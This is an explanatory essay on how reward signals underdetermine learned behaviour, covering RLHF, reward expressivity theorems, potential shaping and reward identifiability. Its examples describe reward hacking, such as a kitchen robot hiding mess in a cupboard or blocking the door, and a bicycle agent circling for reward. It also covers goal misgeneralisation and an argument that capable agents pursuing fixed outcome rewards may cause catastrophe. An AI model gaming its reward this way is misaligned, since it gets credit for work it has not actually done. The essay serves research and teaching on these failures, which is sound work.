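# How far a reward signal fixes the long-run behaviour an AI system is meant to learn

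## What a reward says about behaviour and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning methods train an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, a number that rates the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it tends to earn higher rewards. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and recommender systems this way, and chatbot companies use a version of it to shape how their models answer. Rewards arrive at particular moments or once at the end of a task, but designers usually want a pattern of behaviour that holds over months of use and in situations nobody tried during training. Many patterns can fit the same rewards, so it matters how much of the intended pattern the rewards determine and what has to determine the rest.

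### The basic concepts

The learning system is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position on a chessboard or the text of a conversation so far. The agent takes an action and the state changes. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Running a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. Opponents and users are unpredictable, so one policy can produce many trajectories. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as a game, a conversation or a day's work.

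A reward is the number an agent receives at a step, and a reward function assigns such a number to every state or state-action pair. Van Roy (2025), in the Stanford lecture notes *Reward Learning*, takes chess as the easy case, with a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for all others. This function doesn't specify how to win. A teaching page from the Gureckis Lab compares reward to a class grade, which goes up when the student does better but doesn't show her how to answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto make this a design principle, saying that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve and not how. This lets a chess program find moves that its makers would never have thought of, but it is a drawback when the designer cares how the goal is achieved.

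Rewards at single steps add up to a return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from step $t$ onward, in an episode that ends at step $T$, as

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1}\,\gamma + r_{t+2}\,\gamma^2 + \dots + r_{T-1}\,\gamma^{T-1-t}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the quicker route scores slightly better. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also reads the discount factor as a guess that each step has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of being the last. At ten steps a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a horizon of about two seconds.

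The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there onward under a given policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi\,]$$

Reward and value can easily differ. A chess position with an extra queen has a reward of 0 but a high value for a competent player, because the queen matters only as a means to winning. (In writing on AI alignment, "value" often means a moral principle instead, and Lambert complains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that papers mix the two senses without saying so.) Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. If two policies have the same expected return, the return gives no reason to prefer either.

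For most of what people want from a chatbot, nobody can write the reward function down. Lambert asked two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish; readers can say which poem they like better, but there is no answer key. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from such judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The engineers then train the chatbot's policy to score well with the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference model. In the usual formula, which Van Roy sets out, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

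$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If options A and B have equal scores, choices are predicted to split evenly between them, and if A's score is higher by 1, about 73% of choices are predicted to go to A. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers also replace people with AI judges or with automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code.

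### A kitchen robot

Suppose a household trains a kitchen robot in day-long episodes, with a reward of 1 if the counter is clean at a 6 pm inspection and 0 otherwise. The household wants a counter that is fit to use whenever someone feels like cooking. The robot could achieve this by wiping up every spill immediately. But it would earn the same reward if it left the mess until 5:55 and cleaned then, swept each mess into a cupboard as it appeared, or blocked the kitchen door so that nobody could cook.

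All four policies earn 1. A longer record does not distinguish them, since a thousand inspections give each policy a thousand 1s. Changing the discount factor does not distinguish them either, because every policy collects its reward at the same time of day. If the household adds a small penalty for electricity use, the reward favours the wrong policy, because blocking a door takes less power than wiping a counter all day. And because the return stops at the end of the episode, a cupboard that overflows on Friday does not lower Monday's return.

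The household can tighten the inspection in two ways. The inspector can come at a random minute between 8 am and 6 pm, or can open the cupboard and give a reward of 1 only if there is no mess there either.

| Policy | Random inspection time | Opened cupboard | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe up every spill at once | survives | survives | survives |
| Clean at 5:55 | drops out | survives | drops out |
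| Sweep each mess into the cupboard | survives | drops out | drops out |
| Keep people out of the kitchen | survives | survives | survives |

If breakfast leaves crumbs at 8 am, the policy that cleans at 5:55 pm has a clean counter for only 5 of the 600 minutes, so its expected reward falls below 0.01. Opening the cupboard rules out the policy that hides the mess there. The remaining policies are the one the household wanted and the one that shuts the household out of the kitchen.

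The table overstates the reward for the intended policy, since it assumes that wiping takes no time. Suppose spills lie on the counter for 30 of the 600 minutes before the robot gets to them. Wiping all day then earns 0.95 on average under random inspection, while blocking the door earns 1. The two policies tied under the 6 pm inspection, so random inspection favours blocking the door even though it looks stricter.

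Any member of the household would say that the inspection was obviously meant for a kitchen in use. They would be interpreting the reward using its context, which the number alone does not include. Inverse reward design is an attempt to get a system to do the same.

### Where the pattern stays open

We can distinguish three kinds of behaviour. Intended behaviour is what the designer wants. One can think of it as whatever ranks highest under an intended reward, a function that would order behaviours as the designer would but that usually nobody writes down. Specified behaviour is whatever earns the most under the proxy reward, which is the reward used in training. Learned behaviour is what the trained policy does. In the kitchen example, the 6 pm inspection is the proxy reward. All four policies count as specified behaviour, but the household intended only one of them.

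Between the intention and the learned policy, the pattern can come loose at three places.

A reward may be unable to express the intention. If the robot's reward depends only on the counter's present state, a counter that someone cooked on and the robot wiped earns the same reward as one that nobody touched. The household cares how the counter came to be clean, which no function of its present state can capture. Adding a record of who used the kitchen to the state would solve this case. Lambert notes that the standard framework, in which the reward can depend only on the current state and action, has known limits on what it can express.

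The same feedback may fit several rewards. Suppose the household never writes a reward function, and a reward model has to learn from a thumbs up or down given at six o'clock. A hundred thumbs up for a clean counter fit a reward for clean counters, but they also fit a reward for counters that look clean from the doorway. If the family always leaves the room for the inspection, the same ratings fit a reward for empty kitchens too. This problem occurs on a larger scale in RLHF, where engineers fit reward models to a limited set of comparisons and then apply them to answers that no one compared.

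Training may produce any of several policies that earn the same reward. The four kitchen policies tie in this way under a poor reward, but policies can also tie under a perfect one, because training uses the reward only in situations that come up. Suppose the inspector's rule is flawless and would give 0 to a robot that threw away somebody's food, but only rubbish is left on the counter during training. A policy of binning everything on the counter then earns full reward every day, as does a policy of binning only rubbish. Their rewards differ only once someone leaves food there, such as a birthday cake.

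Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the intended reward. It arises when a reward cannot express the intention, when someone chooses the wrong one of several rewards that fit the feedback, or when a designer writes down the wrong reward. Wang and colleagues define it as the proxy's failure to rank behaviours in the same order as the intended reward. They also write the gap as the intended reward minus the proxy reward, but the ranking is the better test, because a proxy that doubles every intended reward differs from it nearly everywhere and still ranks all policies in the same order.

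Reward hacking is earning high proxy reward through behaviour that the intended reward ranks low. The mess in the cupboard is one example. Another, from the course chapter *AI Safety 101*, is a cleaning robot that makes its own trash so that it can collect rewards for putting it in the bin. Hacking is something a policy does, whereas misspecification is a property of the reward function and may do no harm if training never reaches the behaviour that exploits it. *AI Safety 101* adds that hacking does not always need a badly designed reward, since a bug in the implementation can also cause it. But if "proxy reward" means the numbers that training delivers, a faulty sensor also makes the proxy differ from the intended reward, so most of these cases still involve a mismatch between the two.

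Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of an unintended goal that earned full reward in training. One example is the robot that bins the cake, which does its work well and had nothing wrong with its reward. The term is used loosely. Wang and colleagues list it among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking, and the two can be hard to tell apart in deployed systems, but they need different remedies. A better inspection stops the robot from hiding the mess, but it doesn't save the cake, because the reward was already right and training never included a cake on the counter. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on future general-purpose AI, describes reward hacking as what happens when a system's motivations fit the reward function too well, including its errors and edge cases. In goal misgeneralisation, the motivations fit the reward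 function well only in the kinds of situations that training covered.

### Approved cases and rules

Philosophers knew the logical point behind all this before anyone trained a chatbot. In 1982 Saul Kripke published a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on what it is to follow a rule. Take someone who has only ever added numbers below 57, and who now answers 125 to the question 68 + 57. A sceptic tells her that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

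$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as plus. She may answer that she learned a general instruction rather than a list of sums. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic can reply that the instruction consists of words, which can also be read in a deviant way. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) applies this argument to AI, claiming that any rule or goal has an unspecifiable number of readings and that an advanced machine may find a valid one that people would reject.

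The kitchen example has an analogue of quus. Consider a policy that cleans when at most four people are at home and stands idle when there are more. In a household of four, it earns the same reward as the intended policy until guests bring the number above four, as at a dinner party.

Kripke's sceptic raises a stronger doubt than a designer needs to address. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic asks whether there is any fact about what a speaker meant, not how someone else could find it out. Kripke himself found it intolerable to conclude that nobody ever means anything. The household can assume it knows what it wants, but a finite list of approved evenings does not fully convey this to the robot, whether or not the sceptic is right.

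The argument also doesn't establish which continuation a trained system will adopt. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models and report that models trained on addition score almost perfectly up to the number lengths in their training data, but their accuracy collapses beyond them. Many of the six earlier remedies they examined improved accuracy on longer numbers, some by a good deal, but the sharp collapse remained. They take this as the failure that the plus/quus problem predicts. That seems too strong, because the argument is equally compatible with perfect addition, and a model that has learned the rule but loses track of long numbers would produce similar scores. Barman and colleagues themselves cite findings that success on longer numbers depends heavily on how a model represents the positions of digits and on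 how the data are laid out. These facts about the learner and its training material do much to determine which continuation it adopts, which the approved cases leave open.

Kripke rejects simplicity as an account of what a speaker means, but a network could still tend to learn the simplest rule that fits the reward. In arithmetic, this tendency would favour the intended rule, because plus is simpler than quus. It might not do so in the kitchen example, because blocking the door is also a very simple policy.

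Kripke's own solution is that a use of a word is correct if it survives a community's corrections. Barman and colleagues point out that speakers are corrected in this way all the time, while a model is tested only against a fixed record of past judgements. If a robot's owners can still complain when they find the kitchen door blocked, their complaints give it information that the old inspection scores do not contain.

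## Which patterns of behaviour a reward function can express

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward Is Enough* (2021), claiming that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that the original hypothesis matters because, if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, and every goal amounts to maximising a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. If the hypothesis is true, some reward function also expresses the pattern of behaviour a designer wants, and she only has to find it.

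### Three ways to state a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through a reward. The reward has to be Markov, meaning it depends only on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state), not on anything earlier. Alice can state her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. A trajectory ranking can state a task such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty.

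A designer could also name only the best policy, but that doesn't establish how the other policies rank. On a grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal quickly" doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than staying put. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. Naming a single policy is also too easy a test of what a reward function can express. If the policy takes one fixed action in each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other makes it optimal.

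A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

The obstacle already appears with two states. Suppose the kitchen robot unloads the dishwasher every morning and every evening, and puts the mugs in the left or the right cupboard. The household doesn't mind which cupboard it uses, as long as it is always the same one. Morning and evening alternate whatever the robot does. Write LR for the policy of using the left cupboard in the morning and the right one in the evening, and so on for the others. LL and RR are acceptable, while LR and RL are not. With $r(m, L)$ as the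 reward for choosing left in the morning, the average rewards per unloading are

$$J(LL) = \tfrac{1}{2}[r(m,L) + r(e,L)] \qquad J(RR) = \tfrac{1}{2}[r(m,R) + r(e,R)]$$

$$J(LR) = \tfrac{1}{2}[r(m,L) + r(e,R)] \qquad J(RL) = \tfrac{1}{2}[r(m,R) + r(e,L)]$$

Each of the four rewards appears once in each line, so

$$J(LL) + J(RR) = J(LR) + J(RL)$$

If LL and RR both scored higher than LR and RL, the total for LL and RR would exceed the total for LR and RL, but the two totals are equal for any choice of rewards. Discounting gives mornings and evenings different weights, but the weights are the same for all four policies, so the totals stay equal. Abel and colleagues use the reverse case, in which the acceptable policies take different actions in the two states. They report that changing the discount factor, or how one state leads to another, doesn't let a reward function express it.

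The household could reward the robot for using the left-hand cupboard. The mugs would then always go in the same place, but the reward would also penalise a robot that had good reason to settle on the right-hand one. The household cannot use the reward to express that either cupboard is fine as long as the robot is consistent. Keeping one's word poses the same problem, because the right thing to do today depends on what one said yesterday.

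Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, where the weights are the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take each action in each state. Requiring one policy to beat another by at least $\epsilon$ therefore gives a linear inequality, and linear programming can find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. For the mugs, the requirements $J(LL) \geq J(LR) + \epsilon$ and $J(RR) \geq J(RL) + \epsilon$ add up to $0 \geq 2\epsilon$, so the algorithm finds no suitable reward. It runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, but the input can be long, since ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 policies.

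To see how common failure is, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, these shares don't tell us how often a real designer would face this problem. More sets could be expressed under a weaker test, which lets acceptable policies earn different returns as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. "Use the left cupboard at least once a day" passes only this weaker test, which the mugs example fails. With a reward of 1 for left, LL averages 1, LR and RL average ½, and RR gets 0.

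### Adding memory to the state

The household can remove the obstacle by adding the last cupboard used to the robot's state. It then gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot repeats its last choice and 0 otherwise. After the first unloading, LL and RR receive 1 every time, while LR and RL receive 0. The equation no longer holds because the robot's choices now affect which states it enters, so the four policies no longer visit the same states equally often. For example, a robot that always uses the left cupboard never enters the state "right last time".

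Reward machines are a general form of this remedy. A reward machine has a finite number of memory states, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. The learner receives both the machine's memory state and the environment's state, so the reward is Markov again and standard algorithms work. The reward machine for the mug example needs three memory states: no choice yet, left, and right. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a mining task in which the final reward is 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. Ordinary reward machines output fixed numbers, so they cannot represent noisy rewards, and the paper introduces machines that can.

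Designers can also state the pattern in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, they could require that whenever the stove is on, somebody stays in the kitchen until it is off. For tasks of finite length, software can translate such a formula into a finite-state machine that tracks whether the run so far still satisfies it.

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that reward machines typically handle only regular languages, which are the patterns that a fixed amount of memory can recognise. They cannot check that as many plates went back on the shelf as came off it if the number of plates has no upper limit. The paper replaces the finite machine with a monitor that can count. A reward based on the full history would cover all such cases, but Abel and colleagues warn that the number of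 possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Twenty unloadings with two choices each give over a million possible histories.

Someone has to decide what is worth remembering, and Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that this depends on the goal. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee on the way has to separate the routes that pass the café from those that don't. The robot needs a record of the last cupboard only because the household cares about consistency. If the household hasn't noticed this preference, it will probably leave the record out, and then no reward based on the remaining state can express the preference.

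### When a reward exists

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries, which assign a probability to each history. They prove that a Markov reward matches these preferences if and only if five axioms hold. In the table, A, B and C are lotteries.

| Axiom | Requirement | An aim that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, one is at least as good as the other | Treating justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
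| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better | A limit on the average number of breakages |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety first, with no gain in speed worth any added risk |
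| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ from 0 to 1 | Mugs always in the same cupboard |

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility $u$ for each history such that the better lottery has the higher expected utility. This is already enough for a kind of reward: pay the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened. With the fifth axiom it depends only on the current step, because the utility of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ becomes

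$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The mugs break this axiom because the first step changes which continuation is better. An evening on the left is better after a morning on the left but worse after a morning on the right. The discount $\gamma(t)$ may differ from step to step, but because it lies between 0 and 1, multiplying a preference by it can weaken or erase the preference but cannot reverse it.

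In Abel and colleagues' second counterexample, an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that neither reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't consider separating the two a legitimate goal, since both policies produce identical histories. That is sensible if the environment will never change, but a household that worries about the birthday cake cares what the robot would do in a state that training never reached.

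### Limits, fair shares and risk

Constraints are the most familiar challenge to the hypothesis. Suppose a robot should clean up as many spills as it can while breaking no more than one plate a week on average. Each week, plan A cleans 10 spills and breaks one plate, plan B cleans 30 and breaks two, and plan C does nothing and breaks none. A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot follows either its original plan or C each week, depending on a coin flip. A mixed with C averages 5 spills and half a plate, while B mixed with C averages 15 spills and one plate. The mixture with B is better because it cleans more spills and stays within the limit. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same kind and show that constraints can also violate continuity.

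Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the policy ranking given by a combination of several rewards only if the combination is a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, minimum thresholds and the rule of maximising whichever reward is lowest. For example, a robot that cooks for Ana and Ben might rate each plan by the smaller of their expected numbers of meals. One meal for Ana scores 0 and one meal for Ben scores 0, but a coin flip between them scores ½. This violates independence, under which a mixture of two equally good options can be no better than either. Adding memory to the state doesn't make this aim expressible, because the aim depends on expected meals, which can't be determined from a single history. If the household cares instead about the smaller number of meals actually served each week, a reward can express that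 aim once the state includes a running count of each person's meals.

A designer can also use several rewards and set a threshold for each. Shuwa Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that this can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the mugs, one score could add 1 for choosing left in the morning and subtract 1 for choosing left in the evening, and a second score could do the reverse. LL and RR average 0 on both scores, while LR and RL each average ½ on one of them, so an upper limit of ¼ on each score accepts the first pair and rejects the second without any memory. The result doesn't cover policies that randomise, and a robot that tosses a coin at every unloading also averages 0 on both scores and passes.

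Aversion to risk is harder to express with a reward function. Suppose one policy always returns 5 and another returns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5 to 5. Economists usually model caution by applying a function that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root. The safe policy then scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can apply such a function in general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so it generally can't be the other's square root.

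But the square root of a history's total is still a utility on histories, so it satisfies the first four axioms, and it also satisfies the fifth if the state includes the total so far. The designer can then set the reward at each step to the increase in the total's square root. Skalse and Abate note a related exception for environments in which each state can be reached by only one path, though they discount it because the designer would have to know the environment in detail, whereas keeping a running total takes only a counter. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, cite a 2025 method by Ávila Pires and colleagues that tracks such a "stock" and can be used for aims such as keeping a total within a set range.

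Bowling and colleagues discuss a penalty on the variance of the return. Suppose a coin flip gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the coin flip's result always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is 3 per unit of variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, so the best choice depends on what came before. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend adding to the state, which secures the right choice in this example. But the penalty also violates independence, because it ranks a certain 2 above a certain 0 but a coin flip between 2 and 0 below a certain 0. Adding to the state therefore cannot reproduce the whole ranking.

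Defenders of the hypothesis have two main replies. For aims that break only the fifth axiom, they can enlarge the state or let the reward come from a designer who observes more than the agent does. For aims that break any of the first four, they can deny that the aim is a rational goal. Bowling and colleagues respond similarly to evidence of human irrationality, saying that people's goals are distinct from how they behave in pursuing them. This second reply is convincing for circular preferences, but less so for a limit on average breakages, which is an ordinary requirement for a machine. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can only encode goals whose parts can all be compared and measured on one scale. Engineers don't have to settle the matter, because they can change what training maximises. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for strict priorities,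 constraints and risk, and Abel and Ho class all three as more expressive than Markov reward.

### What could have happened

Skalse and Abate also study modal aims, which concern what is possible rather than what happens. Their example is that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. The household's original wish for a usable counter was also modal, because a robot that blocks the door violates it even on a day when nobody is hungry.

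For any modal aim and any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly. But unless the aim is only nominally modal, no single reward does so in every environment. Suppose a household wants its robot to keep cooking possible. In one flat it could reward an unblocked door, but in another the robot might leave the door open and hide the fuse for the stove. To write the right reward for each flat, somebody would have to list all the states from which cooking is possible. Skalse and Abate object that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped.

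Modal aims fall outside the framework without breaking any of the five axioms, because Bowling and colleagues define goals over histories without reference to the environment. The same history can occur in a kitchen where cooking was possible and in one where it wasn't. A defender could again give the designer more to observe, for instance by having the inspector try the stove. That turns a possibility into an event that can be rewarded or penalised, but only if someone thinks to test it.

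Non-modal tasks can have the same difficulty. Abel and colleagues proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. If the environments are known in advance, their algorithm can search for a common reward. If they are not, a reward that expresses the intended pattern perfectly in training may express a different one in a new environment.

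### Rewards that score only outcomes

Designers often reward results and leave the method open, as with the chess reward for a won position. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a reward as consequentialist if it is a function $r: \mathcal{O} \to \mathbb{R}$ from outcomes to numbers, so the score doesn't depend on the actions that led to the outcome. The paper contrasts such rewards with deontological objectives, which score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate what people do.

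An outcome in this sense can be a whole sequence of observations, so the class is wider than rewards given at the end of an episode. A reward based on a full day of camera footage could reward keeping the mugs in one cupboard, which a Markov reward on morning and evening cannot. No reward in this class can distinguish two policies that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. If the footage shows only the counter, wiping up a spill and hiding it in a cupboard can look alike, so how much of the method the reward can capture depends on what the record includes. In Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent, the outcome consists of future prompts, incoming data and logs from testing and use.

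These rewards are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Marklund and colleagues argue that the same freedom becomes dangerous as agents grow more capable. They give conditions under which virtually any fixed reward of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to a catastrophic outcome. A robot with an untrained network falls over and does no harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to increase that function's value. To avoid this, the designer has to convey information about what she wants, and a message of $k$ bits can carry at most $k$ bits about her intended reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe reward would need an impractically large number of bits.

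The argument assumes an agent that knows its environment and picks whichever policy earns the most proxy reward. It doesn't show that training produces such an agent, and it applies only to rewards that stay fixed. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. The result doesn't cover systems whose actions are scored directly, but that scoring requires someone who can recognise the right actions, and nobody can yet recognise the ones that would lead to a cure for cancer.

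## Which reward functions fit the same feedback

Even when some reward function expresses the intended pattern, a system that learns from feedback still has to find it. One common kind of feedback is a demonstration, in which the system observes a person performing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for a reward function under which the demonstrated policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy earns a higher return. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because all policies then have the same return and every demonstration is optimal. Martin notes in lecture slides that any constant reward also makes every demonstration optimal, and that a reward and five times that reward explain the same behaviour.

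A designer can exclude constant rewards and choose a scale. Other reward functions that fit the feedback are harder to exclude because they look like sensible rewards for a different task.

### Potential shaping and the circling bicycle

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of rewards that share the same optimal policies. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

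$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping changes a reward function by adding the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracting the potential of the state it leaves.

Suppose a path leads from a start through a middle square to a goal, where the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and the original reward is 0 for the first step and 1 for the second. If the middle has a potential of 10 and the other squares have 0, the new rewards are

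$$R'(\text{start}\to\text{middle}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$$

$$R'(\text{middle}\to\text{goal}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -9$$

The original return is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and the new return is the same, $9 + 0.9 \times (-9) = 0.9$. Someone who saw only the reward for the first step would conclude that the middle was the goal, and the reward for the second step makes the real goal look like a place to avoid.

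With potential-based shaping, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so the discounted shaping rewards over $n$ steps sum to $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term is zero if the trajectory ends in a state with potential 0, and it shrinks towards zero if the trajectory never ends. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones.

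Engineers use shaping to speed up learning. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, points out that the ideal potential of a state is its value under an optimal policy. On the path, this gives the start a potential of 0.9 and the middle a potential of 1. Both correct steps then give a reward of 0, while stepping back from the middle to the start gives $0.9 \times 0.9 - 1 = -0.19$. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because each wrong step immediately gives it a negative reward. Writing down this potential would require having already solved the task, so engineers estimate it, for instance from the distance to the goal.

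A bonus is safe only if the agent has to pay it back. Suppose the designer pays 9 for each arrival at the middle and takes nothing back when the agent leaves. Going straight to the goal earns $9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 9.9$. An agent that keeps stepping back and forth between the start and the middle collects 9 on every other step:

$$9\,(1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots) = \frac{9}{1 - 0.81} \approx 47$$

With proper shaping, stepping back to the start gives a reward of $-10$, so the agent gains $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ from a full loop.

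Randløv and Alstrøm, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. As Klassen quotes them, the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It could therefore earn a reward on part of every lap without being penalised on the rest. Ng and colleagues traced bugs of this kind to bonuses that are not derived from a potential function.

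They also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy earn the most reward unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* mention that the proof relies on an assumption about the environment's transitions, and that Porteus had described such transformations in 1975. The converse applies to bonuses that must be safe in every environment. In a single known environment, many other bonuses are harmless, such as one too small to change which policy is best.

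### Sorting rewards into groups

Shaping helps an engineer who already has the right reward, but it leaves anyone trying to infer a reward less sure which one is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much of this uncertainty would remain with unlimited feedback. It calls a reward function partially identifiable if even infinite data can only narrow it to a set of possible reward functions.

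They treat each kind of feedback as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into data. Two reward functions that would produce the same data belong to the same group, and the groups together form the invariance partition of $f$. The learner can find the right group but can't tell which member of it is the true reward. Skalse and colleagues treat the intended use of the reward as another function, $g$, which might turn a reward into an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

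$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

The two rewards for the path belong to the same group if the feedback consists of demonstrations. An engineer who wants an agent to reach the goal can use either, but a psychologist who wants to know which square the demonstrator was trying to reach could infer the wrong square, because one of the rewards gives 9 for the middle and −9 for the goal.

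The following table gives the main results for a fixed environment. An unreachable step is one that no run of the task can include.

| Unlimited feedback | Changes to the reward that leave the feedback the same |
|---|---|
| The policy of a demonstrator who takes all optimal actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible results that keep its average |
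| Exact returns of full trajectories | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, and any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and any change to unreachable steps |
| Error-free comparisons of full trajectories | At least the changes for noisy comparisons, and multiplication by a positive number |

Comparisons of short clips follow different rules, because the potentials at a clip's two ends need not cancel.

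A perfect demonstrator reveals the least about the reward function, because they only ever show the best action. Suppose a member of the household shows the robot how to deal with a spill, and always wipes it up. Her behaviour fits a reward of 1 for wiping, 0.9 for leaving the spill and −100 for throwing the dishes out of the window. It fits equally well if the last two rewards are swapped. The difference doesn't matter if the robot learns to wipe up every spill, but it does if training falls short of the optimal policy, as it often will.

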